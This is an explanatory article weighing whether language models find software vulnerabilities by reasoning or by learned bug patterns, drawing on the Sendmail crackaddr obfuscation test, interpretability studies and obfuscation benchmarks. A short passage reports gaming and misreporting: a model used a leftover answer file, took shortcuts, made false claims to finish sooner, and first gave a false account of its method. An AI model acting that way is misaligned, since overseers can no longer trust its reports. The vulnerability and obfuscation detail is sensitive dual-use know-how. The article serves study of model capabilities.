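# Whether large language models find security vulnerabilities through understanding or through breadth of learned patterns

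## Two explanations of how models find flaws, and what each predicts

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and source code to predict how a text continues. Since 2024, researchers have used them to search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what the software should forbid. Google Project Zero (2024), a team of vulnerability researchers, reported that an AI agent (a model that can run tools and act on the results) had found an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team believed this was the first public case of an agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. By February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic had validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source projects. A month later, *Partnering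 with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, found in two weeks of searching. Vulnerabilities like these, which the software's maintainers did not know about, are called zero-days.

People who accept that models find vulnerabilities still disagree about how they do it. One explanation is that a model works out what a program does and where its rules can be broken. The other is that it has read so many bug reports and patches that it recognises known kinds of flaw wherever they recur. If the second explanation is right, when a model finds no flaws in a program, the maintainer has some evidence that familiar kinds of flaw are absent but little evidence about other kinds.

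### A flaw in nine lines

Here is an invented piece of a web application that shows customers their invoices:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    user = current_user(request)
    if user is None:
        return error(401, "Please log in")
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
        return error(404, "No such invoice")
    return page("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
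```

A customer who logs in and opens invoice 1041 can change the number in the address to 1042 and read a stranger's invoice. The code checks that the customer has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and it lets a user get another user's data by changing an identifier in a request. Adding one line that compares the invoice's owner with the user fixes the flaw. The code before and after the fix forms a patched pair.

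The `current_user` function could contain a different mistake. If it accepted a name from the visitor's browser without checking it, anyone could pose as any customer. That would be an authentication bypass, which lets someone act as a logged-in user without proving who they are. The web address in the first line is part of the program's attack surface, meaning all the places where an outsider's input or requests can reach its code.

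Two public catalogues would cover the invoice flaw. A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in one product, so this flaw would get its own number. A CWE entry describes a kind of weakness, and the invoice flaw would share CWE-639 with every other IDOR.

"Customers see only their own invoices" is an invariant, a rule the program must always obey, but it appears in none of the nine lines. The same code would be correct if it served recipes on a cooking site where every member may read everything. Breaking the rule also causes no visible failure. A fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures, could request a million invoices and record a million well-formed pages. It has no oracle here, meaning no automatic signal that it has triggered a flaw. Memory flaws usually provide one, because a program that writes past the space it set aside for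 its data will often crash, and checking tools catch many of the cases where it doesn't.

### Four levels of discovery

A model could report the invoice flaw through recall, without looking closely at the code. If someone had published a report of the bug before the model's training cutoff (the date after which published material is absent from its training data), the model might repeat what it learned from that report.

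Class matching requires more of the model, which has to spot a known kind of flaw in new code. It has never seen a discussion of this program, but it has seen many functions that take a number from a web address, fetch the record and return it without checking who owns it, along with reports explaining why that is dangerous.

Illustrating program reasoning takes a harder example. Suppose the developers add the ownership check, but the program also lets customers merge two accounts. The merging function moves the other account's invoices to the requesting account before emailing the other account's holder to ask for consent. Each function looks sound when read alone, but together they let any customer request a merge with a stranger's account, read the stranger's invoices and cancel the merge. To find this flaw, a model has to work out from the program's behaviour how one of its rules can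 be broken.

The last level is discovering a kind of flaw that no catalogue lists yet. Whoever first worked out that an overlong input could overwrite a program's return address, and so give an attacker control of the program, made this kind of discovery. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes finding a new class of vulnerability as uncommon for anyone.

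### Why "patterns" and "understanding" overlap

"Pattern matching" and "understanding" can each refer to more than one of these levels. "Pattern matching" can mean remembering a particular report, reacting to a risky function name, or recognising a dangerous flow of data whatever the variables are called. In *How LLMs Reason About Code Vulnerabilities*, the detection researcher erroristotle sees shallow matching on surface signals as the dominant failure, and contrasts it with the harder work of following an outsider's input through several functions or noticing that a flag elsewhere makes an apparent bug harmless. But erroristotle, writing about models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 generation, also guesses that they do a kind of pattern matching "at the semantic level". On an easy flaw, this kind of matching is hard to tell from reasoning. To match the invoice code to IDOR by its meaning,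 a model must see that the number comes from the user and is used without a check, which is already a small piece of program analysis. "Understanding" can mean anything from that analysis to a grasp of what the software is for.

Examples that Carlini and colleagues described in February 2026 show a mixture of understanding and learned patterns. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing and then manual analysis, but neither found a flaw. It then read the code's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the protection. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, it searched for function calls that are frequently vulnerable and found several consecutive calls to `strcat`, which joins pieces of text without checking that the result fits. Of the published examples, this is the closest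 to plain class matching. But the model still had to establish that the text could exceed the space allotted to it in this program, in code that was hard for fuzzers to reach because of its many preconditions.

The third find was in CGIF, a library for GIF images, whose code assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. GIF's compression method, LZW, keeps a table of recurring sequences. When the table fills up, the encoder inserts a "clear" marker into its output, and with the right image the output grows larger than the input and overruns its buffer. Buffer overruns are among the oldest kinds of flaw, and LZW is textbook material, so both the category of flaw and the key fact came from learned knowledge. But no textbook covered CGIF's mistaken assumption or which image would break it. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could run every line and branch of the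 library and still miss the bug, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations.

Google Project Zero's 2024 SQLite find is even less clear-cut. A field in SQLite normally holds a column number, but it holds −1 when a query refers to a row's internal identifier. One function did not allow for the −1 and wrote to memory before the start of an array. The team gave its agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to find related problems that remained. The agent first suggested, vaguely, that the problem might be "incorrect constraint handling". It tried a test that came with the change, which failed because an extension was missing, and then switched to a built-in feature that it seemed to know from training. This caused a crash, but from a slightly different bug than the one it was looking for. The agent explained the cause precisely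 and built a query aimed at it only after the crash. Such an explanation can be entirely correct and still give no evidence that the model had the idea beforehand. The crash also came from an assertion, a line in which SQLite's developers had stated that the computed position must lie between 0 and 2, so people had supplied the invariant that served as the oracle.

### The case for patterns

Thomas Ptacek, who spent fifteen years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, makes the best-known argument that the work suits language models. In his 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, he argues that a model already contains correlations across vast amounts of source code and the whole library of documented bug classes before anyone gives it a task. Finding a vulnerability, he says, means matching code against those classes and then solving for reachability and exploitability.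 Both are search problems, he argues, and an agent can keep trying exploits without getting bored, with each attempt either working or failing.

Ptacek's evidence is a procedure that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described to him. A short script gives the model the same prompt for each file in a project, asking it to find an exploitable vulnerability and to start from that file. A second pass gives each report back to the model to verify. Ptacek puts the pipeline's success rate at almost 100%. Changing the starting file sends each run down a different path through the code, and he compares the repeated attempts to pulls on a slot machine.

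The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) summarized Ptacek's essay as baked-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. This leaves out solving for reachability, which is half of Ptacek's description. Solving for reachability means working out whether an outsider's input can make the program reach the flawed line, and under which conditions. The answer depends on the specific program, so this is program reasoning in the terms used above. Ptacek's account contains both explanations, and he does not seem to think they compete.

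One of Ptacek's examples is weaker than it looks because it uses a famous bug, and a model that produced it now could be reproducing it from its training data. Years ago, someone noticed that web applications built on the Rails framework accepted data in a format called YAML, that the YAML code would create arbitrary objects, and that an attacker could chain the start-up code of those objects to run commands. Ptacek supposes that a model trained on all open-source web frameworks already holds such a chain latently and would produce it on request, which may well be true.

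Ptacek also reports an objection from an unnamed researcher, whom he calls the smartest he knows. The researcher agrees that agents will produce working zero-days in more or less everything, but sees these results as variations on well-documented techniques. Many other techniques have never been documented, the researcher argues, and it isn't yet clear whether models can reproduce them. Ptacek grants that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field, but replies that most exploit development "isn't new science" and that his own most consequential finds tended to be the boring ones.

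The two explanations hardly differ on what models have done, since under both the flaws found so far are of known kinds. They differ on how much of the field lies outside those kinds. Undocumented techniques suggest a good test. A method that a few dozen specialists know but nobody has published would be absent from the training data, so a model that arrived at it must have worked it out. The test is awkward to run because outsiders have no way of knowing that the method existed.

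Most security issues that people discover each year are variants or instances of earlier patterns, according to CSET. It argues that what critics see as a limitation of language models, that they lack creativity and mostly reflect their training data, can therefore be a strength in finding vulnerabilities. CSET says that pattern matching helps less with flaws that involve complex business logic or many changes of state between components, and with judgments about a program's broader attack surface. CSET's argument explains why a model that only matched patterns would do well, but it is not evidence that models work only that way.

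*VulnLLM-R* (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same premise. It argues that most machine-learning models learn and match patterns, which limits how well they generalize to unseen programs and unfamiliar flaws. Its remedy was to train a small model specifically to reason about vulnerabilities, which treats the limit as a result of how people train detectors.

### People work from variants too

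If finding a flaw that resembles an older one shows a lack of understanding, then most human researchers lack it too. The Record reports that, by Google's count, more than 40% of the zero-days seen in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. Attackers got a good part of their results by looking for flaws similar to known ones.

Google Project Zero built its 2024 experiment on variant analysis, the search for relatives of a bug that developers have already fixed. The team argued that this suited the models of the day better than open-ended research, because a known bug removes much of the ambiguity and gives the search a definite theory to start from. The bug its agent found was only loosely related to the change it started from, but the team noted that this commonly happens to people too, since understanding one bug in a codebase often leads a researcher to others. In *On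 LLMs and vulnerability research*, the security researcher devansh argues more generally that many bugs that feel new are familiar ideas combined in an unusual place, and that both people and models find them by putting together things they already know.

People reason when they look for variants of known flaws, so the fact that a flaw belongs to a known class doesn't show that a model found it through learned patterns. It doesn't show that the model found it through understanding either, because the way people find variants isn't evidence that models reason too.

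### The case for inferred intent

Carlini and colleagues at Opus 4.6's developer wrote in February 2026 that the model "reads and reasons about code the way a human researcher would". They listed three ways it does this: looking at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had addressed, spotting patterns that tend to cause problems, and understanding a piece of logic well enough to know what input would break it. Ptacek would call the first two pattern matching.

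In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim about a later model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. It concerns logic bugs, which arise from a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. They say the model reliably distinguishes intended behaviour from actual behaviour. For example, they say it understands that a login function should admit only authorised users, even when the code contains a way around this. If models can do this generally, class matching is a poor description of them. But the example is about the easiest available, because the purpose of a login function must be among the best documented in software and is clear from the function's name. The same post lists complete authentication bypasses among the model's finds in web applications, but withholds the details because the software's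 owners had not yet patched them, so readers could not check whether harder cases support the claim.

Anthropic repeats the claim on its product page *Claude Security*, which contrasts scanners that match code against prewritten rules with a tool that reasons about how code behaves. Outperforming fixed rules is weak evidence of understanding, since a model that had learned flexible patterns from millions of examples would do so too. Anthropic's researchers have been more careful elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) quotes them as calling models highly capable at inferring the intent of source code and its invariants, but also reports that they regard forming the right hypothesis from source code alone as a continuing challenge.

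### What each account predicts

We can test the accounts once we work out what each predicts under particular conditions. The table compares class matching with program reasoning because those are the levels in dispute.

| Condition | If class matching does the work | If program reasoning does the work | Does the result separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug postdates training | Finds continue for known kinds of flaw | Finds continue | No. Only recall predicts failure |
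| Names and layout change | Finds drop if the match is on wording, and hold if it is on data flow | Finds mostly hold, with some loss because the code is harder to read | Only for matching on wording |
| The flaw is patched | The alarm persists, because the code looks almost the same | The alarm stops, and the model can explain why the fix works | Yes, if the explanation counts |
| No oracle exists | False alarms multiply, because nothing filters the guesses | Certainty falls, but the model can still argue from the rule to its breach | Partly |
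| The flaw depends on unstated intent | Finds hold where the program follows custom and fail where its rule is unusual | Finds hold wherever the rest of the program reveals the rule | Yes, for unusual rules |

The first row shows that finding a zero-day does not favor reasoning over class matching, because both predict it. Carlini and colleagues make the popular argument that such a discovery is genuine because an unknown vulnerability cannot have appeared in the training data. This is nearly conclusive against recall, although a bug unknown to the maintainers may still match one published for a related project. It does not rule out class matching, which also predicts large numbers of finds, because broad knowledge of bug classes is useful in every project that contains them. Finding bugs that fuzzers miss does not separate the two explanations either. Google Project Zero spent 150 CPU-hours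 fuzzing without rediscovering its SQLite bug, but a matcher that reads code has the same advantage over random input that a reasoner has.

Both explanations can account for a model that does well on textbook flaws and badly on flaws that span a whole system. Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security company Theori, says in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) that frontier models understand well-documented vulnerability classes better, and that those classes are also simpler and need less context. The gap could therefore come from a scarcity of examples, which would fit learned patterns, or from the difficulty of the reasoning, which would fit understanding. Separating the two explanations would require testing models on flaws that are common in the literature but hard to trace, or rare but easy.

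Changing the names and layout in a program tests whether a model relies on the crudest kind of pattern matching. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 22 models on a standard set of small test programs and found that changing names alone misled some of them, even though the flaws were the same. Those models were relying on the words in the code. A model that passes may be reasoning, or it may be matching patterns deeper than words, and this test can't be used to distinguish the two.

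Patched code provides a stronger test, because the correct answer changes while most of the code stays the same. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that detectors trained on labelled examples, without having to write out their reasoning, kept flagging code after it was repaired because it still did the same job in the same way. This is the error expected of a pattern matcher, although these were specially trained detectors, not the agents that found the zero-days. Even a correct verdict doesn't establish understanding, since an added ownership check is itself a familiar pattern. *Beyond True or False* (2026) therefore graded the models' reasons too. On a score that combines the share of bugs found with the share of alarms that are correct, strong models such as Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro reached about 60 to 65% on detection. When the reasoning also had to be right,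 they scored roughly 29 to 50%. Newer models may do better, but the gap is enough reason to distrust any test that records only "vulnerable" or "safe".

Both accounts predict worse performance when no oracle exists, because even a good reasoner makes mistakes that a crash would have exposed. The important measurement is how much performance remains. Researchers can also build the missing oracle. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system called Code-Augur that writes inferred invariants into a program as assertions, then uses a fuzzer to try to violate them. One such invariant is that two records of an audio format must agree on the number of channels. Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other agent systems on two benchmarks. Because the fuzzer does the searching, the evidence about the model is the quality of the invariants it proposed.

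The two explanations differ most on unstated intent. Suppose the invoice program serves accountants, who may read any invoice of a firm they work for but must lose access the day they stop working for it. A model that has learned only the customary rule would recommend checking that the reader owns the invoice, which would lock out every accountant, and it might miss that a former accountant still has access. The true rule appears only in how the program's other functions treat accountants, so a model would have to infer it from them. Some intentions can't be inferred this way. Wesie gives the example of how many requests per second a service should expect, which often appears nowhere in the code. No reader of the code could find a flaw that depends on such an intention, so a model's failure to find one is not evidence against either explanation.

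## A famous Sendmail bug in its original and obfuscated forms

A researcher can test how much recall contributes by taking a bug that models have almost certainly read about and disguising the code until a model no longer recognises it. In 2026 the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model used for the 500 finds that Carlini and colleagues reported. He chose `crackaddr()`, a function in the mail server Sendmail that processes email addresses. Mark Dowd found a buffer overflow there in 2002 by reading the code, and the bug became public the next year as CVE-2002-1337. CIRCL's *CVE-2002-1337 (GCVE-0-2002-1337)* (2004) lists Sendmail versions 5.79 to 8.12.7 as affected.

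Iozzo concluded that the model was "primarily pattern-matching". His results show that recognising this bug helped the model find it much faster, but they are weaker evidence of how the model works when it recognises nothing.

### How the write limit drifts

The function copies an address into a buffer of fixed size, one character at a time. It keeps a limit, which starts a little before the end of the buffer, and writes a character only while its position is below that limit. On an opening bracket, it should lower the limit by one to keep a place free for the closing bracket. When the closing bracket arrives, it can raise the limit again. The flawed code raises the limit but never lowers it. Here is the logic in simplified Python notation:

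```python
limit = SIZE - 10              # ten places kept in reserve
for ch in address:
    if ch == "(" and not inside:
        inside = True          # missing: limit = limit - 1
    elif ch == ")" and inside:
        inside = False
        limit = limit + 1
    if position < limit:
        buffer[position] = ch
        position = position + 1
```

Each matched pair of brackets raises the limit by one place. The first ten pairs only use up the reserve. After that, the limit lies beyond the end of the buffer, and a long enough address makes the function overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The code doesn't state the invariant that the limit must never rise above its starting point.

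The example uses round brackets, but the bug in Sendmail itself was in the handling of angle brackets. Last Stage of Delirium (2003), a group of Polish researchers, explained this soon after the disclosure in *Technical analysis of the remote sendmail vulnerability*, and also calculated how far the limit could move. In Sendmail, the limit starts at position 250. After *x* pairs, the brackets have filled 2*x* places and the limit is at 250 + *x*. The function stops writing when its position reaches the limit, so 2*x* ≤ 250 + *x*, and *x* can be at most 250. The limit can therefore move by about the length of the whole buffer.

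The bug in this code is a missing line, which does no harm until the loop has run many times. Every existing line is correct, and the code checks the limit before every write, which is what a reviewer would look for.

The security researcher Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, made a shorter version of the function to show why automatic tools struggled with it. In *Static analysis challenge*, Dullien (2011) attributed the difficulty to an implicit state machine. What the loop does next depends on which brackets are open, but the code never defines these states explicitly. Tools that approximate many possible executions at once tend to merge the states, so they can't distinguish the flawed version from a correct one. Tools that follow every path separately have too many to check. Dullien counted eight paths through the loop and at least nine passes, which gave 2²⁷ possibilities,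 or about 134 million, though he called the calculation completely incorrect and useful only for the insight.

The bug then became a standard challenge. Cromulence's *Challenge Information* describes a version the company wrote for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic hacking systems that ended in 2016. One of the seven finalists exploited it. The security blogger mechanicalnull, who traced the bug's history, thinks this system's fuzzer probably produced the exploit.

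### Four versions

Iozzo gave the model four versions of the function, each harder to recognise or read than the original source.

| Version | What the model had to work with | Time | Did it recognise the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Sendmail's own code, with the function's name | Under 4 minutes | Yes |
| Dullien's rewrite | A short, widely discussed example | Under 4 minutes | Yes |
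| Compiled binary | Machine code, with the function's name still attached | Under 4 minutes | Yes |
| Stripped and obfuscated binary | Machine code without names, deliberately scrambled | About 45 minutes | No |

Recognition alone could explain the three fast results. Dullien's published file names the function `copy_it`, but the comment at the top mentions crackaddr and describes the missing step. The missing line also appears in the code, commented out. A model that learned from this file, or from the many discussions of the bug since 2003, could give the right answer by recall, without following the limit through the loop.

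All four versions contained the flaw, so a model that reported the overflow whenever it recognised crackaddr would have been right every time. Dullien had already published two files that could be used to check for this, one that lowers the limit correctly and one that doesn't, and had asked for tools that would flag only the vulnerable one. If Opus 4.6 had reported the overflow in the safe file too, that would have been strong evidence of recall. If it had cleared the safe file and pointed to the line that made it safe, recall would be a much less convincing explanation.

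Dullien's rewrite also changes which brackets cause the bug. It handles angle brackets correctly but not round ones, so a model that repeated the 2003 analysis would blame the wrong pair. Naming the right pair would be weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model could be repeating Dullien's explanation, which is also public.

### What obfuscation changes

Opus 4.6 took more than eleven times as long on the obfuscated binary as on any other version. Iozzo attributes this to the model losing the pattern it was relying on. But unlike the plain binary, this version had both its names removed and its code scrambled. Removing the names takes away the easiest way to recognise the bug, while scrambling makes the code harder to follow even for someone who has never heard of crackaddr. Testing a stripped binary without obfuscation would have separated the two effects. If Opus 4.6 had solved that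 version in five minutes without recognising the bug, most of the delay would have come from the scrambling.

Obfuscators are designed to make code exhausting for people to analyze. One common method, control-flow flattening, cuts a function into blocks and puts them all inside a loop, where a changing number decides which block runs next. The code's layout then no longer shows the order of the steps. The bug in crackaddr depends on that order, so flattening hides one state machine inside another. Another method replaces simple arithmetic with longer, equivalent expressions. For example, `limit + 1` can become `(limit XOR 1) + 2 × (limit AND 1)`, where XOR and AND compare the two numbers bit by bit. This would make the line that reveals the crackaddr bug hard to recognize.

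Iozzo reported that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, was a dead end on the obfuscated binary. This doesn't seem to be a general limit of the model. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) tested Opus 4.6 on programs obfuscated with Tigress, which Iozzo also used. The model had to use static analysis to recover a password from a small program that checked it. The program stored only a scrambled form of the password and compared the scrambled input with it, so the model had to work out the scrambling and reverse it.

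Opus 4.6 solved 8 of the 20 programs that Elastic could evaluate. It needed about 8 minutes when flattening and disguised arithmetic were combined, compared with 2 minutes for the program without obfuscation. It still succeeded with the most aggressive settings for the same two methods, but took about 35 minutes. So the model can sometimes recover what a program does even when its names are gone and its layout is uninformative.

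The model no longer succeeded when Elastic added further layers of obfuscation. It failed to recover the password from any of the seven most heavily obfuscated programs, including one that only added disguised constants to flattening and disguised arithmetic. A second copy of the model supervised the first and ended most of these attempts after flagging it as stuck or guessing by brute force. Elastic thinks more time and some guidance might have changed the outcome.

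The password program is only loosely comparable to crackaddr. It used a standard random-number formula with well-known constants, which a model can recognise even in scrambled code, and once the model had identified the scrambling it could work backwards to a definite answer. Finding the Sendmail flaw means noticing that a limit drifts over many passes, with no sign in advance that anything is wrong. Failing at the second task after succeeding at the first might therefore reflect the difficulty of the bug, the amount of obfuscation or a real dependence on familiar code, and testing one bug in four versions can't distinguish between these explanations.

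### Finding the crash by trial

Opus 4.6 ran the obfuscated binary on different inputs and watched for a crash. Success with this method is weak evidence of reasoning, because a fuzzer can do the same. mechanicalnull ran AFL++, a modern fuzzer, on Dullien's rewrite using one laptop core, and it repeatedly found a crash in under three minutes. Fuzzing also exposed the bug in the original function within minutes, after the function was taken out of Sendmail and fitted with a tool that detects bad memory writes.

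The small numbers in the code helped the fuzzer. It keeps inputs that make the program behave in new ways, but past a certain number of brackets, an input with a few more no longer counts as new. When mechanicalnull doubled either the buffer or the ten-place reserve in Dullien's rewrite, the fuzzer found no crash in 24 hours.

A better test for a model would be to double the reserve. Blind trial would then be much less likely to work, but a solver who understood that each pair of brackets moves the limit would only need a longer address. If Opus 4.6 solved the enlarged version about as quickly as the original, it would probably have worked out the drift.

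Relying on crashes can also miss bugs. Last Stage of Delirium tried to crash Sendmail on 15 combinations of operating system and Sendmail build, and 11 of them kept running. According to the group, this was because on most systems no important data lay directly behind the buffer. Without a memory checker, someone who waited for a crash would have missed the flaw on most of the 15, even though they could have found it on all of them by reading the code.

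### When Iozzo forbade execution

In further runs, Iozzo did not let the model execute the program. In some of them, Opus 4.6 built a simulator or an emulator to reproduce what the program would do. In one run, it found the answer in a file left over from earlier work, so it no longer had to find the flaw and the run is not evidence about program analysis. Elastic Security Labs similarly found in its own tests that Opus 4.6 looked for shortcuts when a problem was hard and sometimes made false claims to finish sooner.

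The simulators and emulators are the best evidence against Iozzo's conclusion, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the model built. An emulator that imitates the processor has to carry out each machine instruction correctly. Manuals document those instructions in detail, and imitating them doesn't require knowing what crackaddr is for or where its limit fails. Once the emulator works, the model can go back to trying inputs, so building one does little to weaken the evidence that the model searches by trial and error.

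A simulator that reimplements the function's logic is different, because to write one the model has to work out from scrambled code what the loop does with each character and how the limit changes. This is program reasoning, even if the model then finds the crash by testing the simulator. Human analysts also write simulators when they can't run a program safely, and this isn't usually seen as a sign that they don't understand the code.

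Elastic saw related behaviour on its hardest programs, some of which ran inside two nested virtual machines. Each machine had an invented instruction set, so no manual could have covered it. Opus 4.6 recovered the outer machine's instructions and worked on an emulator for it, but this used up most of its budget before it reached the password. This is hard to describe as matching against known programs, although reverse engineers have written about the general method for years.

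"Primarily pattern-matching" therefore fits the first three versions better than the last. For those three, the simplest explanation is that the model recalled a famous bug, though Iozzo's design can't rule out that it also checked the code. On the obfuscated binary, the model found the flaw without recognising it as the famous bug, using methods that ranged from trial and error to something close to analysis. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a later model. A repeat would be more informative if it included Dullien's good file, a stripped binary without obfuscation and a version with a larger reserve.

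### The model's account of its own method

Opus 4.6 at first gave a false account of how it had solved the problem, and then withdrew it. Iozzo's experiment shows that a fluent explanation proves little about how a model found a bug. Published vulnerability reports usually describe the code first, then the flaw, then an input that triggers it. A model that has learned from thousands of such reports can describe its own discovery in the same order, even if it found the crash first and read the code afterwards.

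The model's corrected account deserves more belief than the one it withdrew only if something outside the model supports it. Both are text that the model produced about itself, and models often change their answers when someone doubts them. For an agent, the log of its commands can provide this support. It can show that the model ran the program on dozens of inputs before it described any flaw, or that it opened a file containing the answer. But the log can't show why the model chose those inputs. It may have chosen them because of a half-formed idea about the limit, because of general knowledge of what breaks email parsers, or for no particular reason.

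The same problem affects the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. This text is better evidence of how the model was reasoning than a summary written afterwards, but it may still leave out what decided the answer. A correct prediction made before any test is more convincing. If a model predicts that the limit will rise by one for each pair of brackets, and the program does this, the model had the right idea, regardless of any explanation it later produces for where the idea came from.

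### Looking inside smaller models

Researchers with access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can study its computations directly instead of relying on self-reports. Outsiders can't access the weights of Opus 4.6, so the published work uses much smaller open-weight models. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) disabled parts of Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with two billion parameters and 26 layers, to see what changed. They gave it 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable.

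For the causal tests they kept only functions that the model had judged correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. When they replaced the activity of layer 11 with its average value, the model flagged only 6% of the vulnerable functions but still passed 65% of the safe ones. Disabling just 20 neurons in layer 7 cut the share of vulnerable functions it flagged to 51%. Both layer 11 and these neurons clearly matter to the verdict. Because of how the functions were selected, the figures describe how the model reaches its correct answers and don't measure how often it is correct.

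Al Atiiq and colleagues also found that certain attention heads, the components that select which parts of the text to draw on, focused sharply on safe code and only diffusely on vulnerable code. They called these heads safety detectors and suggested that the model detects signs of safety, such as a bounds check, and flags a function when they are missing. Most of the heads are in early layers, which the researchers took to mean that the classification depends more on local syntax than on deeper meaning. Such a model would probably classify crackaddr as safe, since the function checks its limit before every write.

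The causal results don't fit this account well. If the model flags a function because signs of safety are missing, disabling a safety detector should make it flag more functions. The published results cover only one of the five highest-ranked heads, and disabling it had the opposite effect. The model flagged only 61.5% of the vulnerable functions and still passed 95% of the safe ones. The experiment identifies components that the model needs, but the description of what they compute is still a guess.

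A larger study also points towards class matching, though it included no causal test. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of eight open models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers typically scored 0.88 at telling one kind of flaw from another, but at best 0.65 at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. The models' activity thus carried much clearer information about the kind of code than about whether it was safe.

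Comparing the vulnerable and patched versions of the same code gave a better result. In 87 to 88% of pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along one consistent direction in the model's internal activity. Melo and colleagues interpret this to mean that models represent relative risk more reliably than absolute risk. But security fixes often add a check, so the direction may partly reflect the added code. And because the researchers measured the activity without altering it, their results can't show that a model uses this information when asked whether a function is safe.

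## Whether detection survives changes to the code's appearance

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most leading models, but they can test how the models respond to changes in code. A researcher rewrites a vulnerable program so that it looks different but behaves the same, then asks a model whether each version is vulnerable. A model that relies on what the code does should give the same answer for both. If the answers differ, the code's appearance probably influenced them.

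Here is an invented function that takes money out of an account:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if amount > account.balance:
        return False
    account.balance = account.balance - amount
    return True
```

The function refuses amounts larger than the balance but accepts negative ones, so a customer who withdraws −100 ends up with 100 more. The next version changes only the names:

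```python
def f(a, b):
    if b > a.c:
        return False
    a.c = a.c - b
    return True
```

Control-flow flattening, introduced with the Sendmail experiment, keeps the names but hides the order of the steps:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    step = 2
    while True:
        if step == 0:
            account.balance = account.balance - amount
            step = 3
        elif step == 1:
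            return False
        elif step == 2:
            step = 1 if amount > account.balance else 0
        elif step == 3:
            return True
```

The flattened version is tedious to read, but a patient reader can recover the original by following `step` from 2 to 0 to 3. Renaming, however, leaves nothing in the second version to show that `a.c` is money. If it were a thermostat setting, a negative `b` might be legitimate. The names were the only evidence of the rule that the code breaks, so even a perfect reasoner could miss this flaw unless the rest of the program revealed the rule. Renaming doesn't remove the evidence of memory flaws like Sendmail's, because writing past the end of a buffer is wrong whatever the buffer is called.

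### Fifteen models and twelve kinds of rewrite

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, ran this test on 15 models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama families. They used 565 vulnerable files: 210 in Python, 143 in C, 128 in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs) and 84 in C++.

The researchers sorted 19 rewriting techniques into three classes. Layout techniques change names, comments, spacing or the choice of language constructs, and can move part of the code into a second programming language. Data-flow techniques change how a program stores its values, for example by replacing a constant with a calculation. Control-flow techniques include flattening and virtualization. Virtualization translates the program into an invented instruction set and adds an interpreter to run it. They merged some techniques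 to get 12 kinds of rewrite, which GPT-4o carried out.

A model succeeded if it reported the right type of vulnerability, even if it also reported wrong ones. The table shows how often two of the models succeeded on some of the rewrites.

| Rewrite | Class | o3-mini on Solidity | DeepSeek-R1 on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89% | 29% |
| Names replaced | Layout | 84% | 24% |
| Comments deleted | Layout | 82% | 35% |
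| Assembly language mixed in | Layout | 73% | 28% |
| Constants disguised | Data flow | 88% | 23% |
| Flattening | Control flow | 83% | 30% |
| Virtualization | Control flow | 76% | 5% |

Overall success rates often changed little, even though many individual verdicts flipped. Across all combinations of model, file and rewrite, models missed a flaw after the rewrite that they had identified before it in 7.5% of cases for Python and 10.7% for Solidity, with C and C++ in between. In 6.4 to 8.1% of cases, they identified a flaw only after the rewrite.

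The percentages understate the losses because they include cases in which the model had already missed the flaw. In C++, the 15 models identified an average of about 19% of the flaws in the original files. In 9.2% of all cases, a rewrite made a model miss a flaw it had identified in the original, so the models lost nearly half of what they had found. In Solidity, they identified about 58% of the flaws in the original files and lost a little under a fifth of those after a rewrite.

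Virtualization reduced detection the most, with an attack success rate of about 80% on the C and C++ files. This is weak evidence of pattern matching, because virtualization replaces ordinary code with code in an invented instruction set, which a human reader would also have to work out before finding the flaw.

GPT-4o could also easily have dropped the flaw when it turned each C file into an interpreter and a program for it, since the files averaged 256 lines. Li and colleagues found that models failed more often when a rewrite made the code simpler, and they suggest that simplification removes context the models rely on. The results would look the same if GPT-4o sometimes removed the flaw while simplifying the code.

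### When the disguise helped

DeepSeek-R1 identified more flaws in the C files after GPT-4o had deleted the comments. Li and colleagues suggest that such improvements occur because some rewrites remove misleading cues. This is plausible for comments, which describe what a developer believed the code did. If they are right, this is further evidence that the model's assessment of the original code depended partly on appearance.

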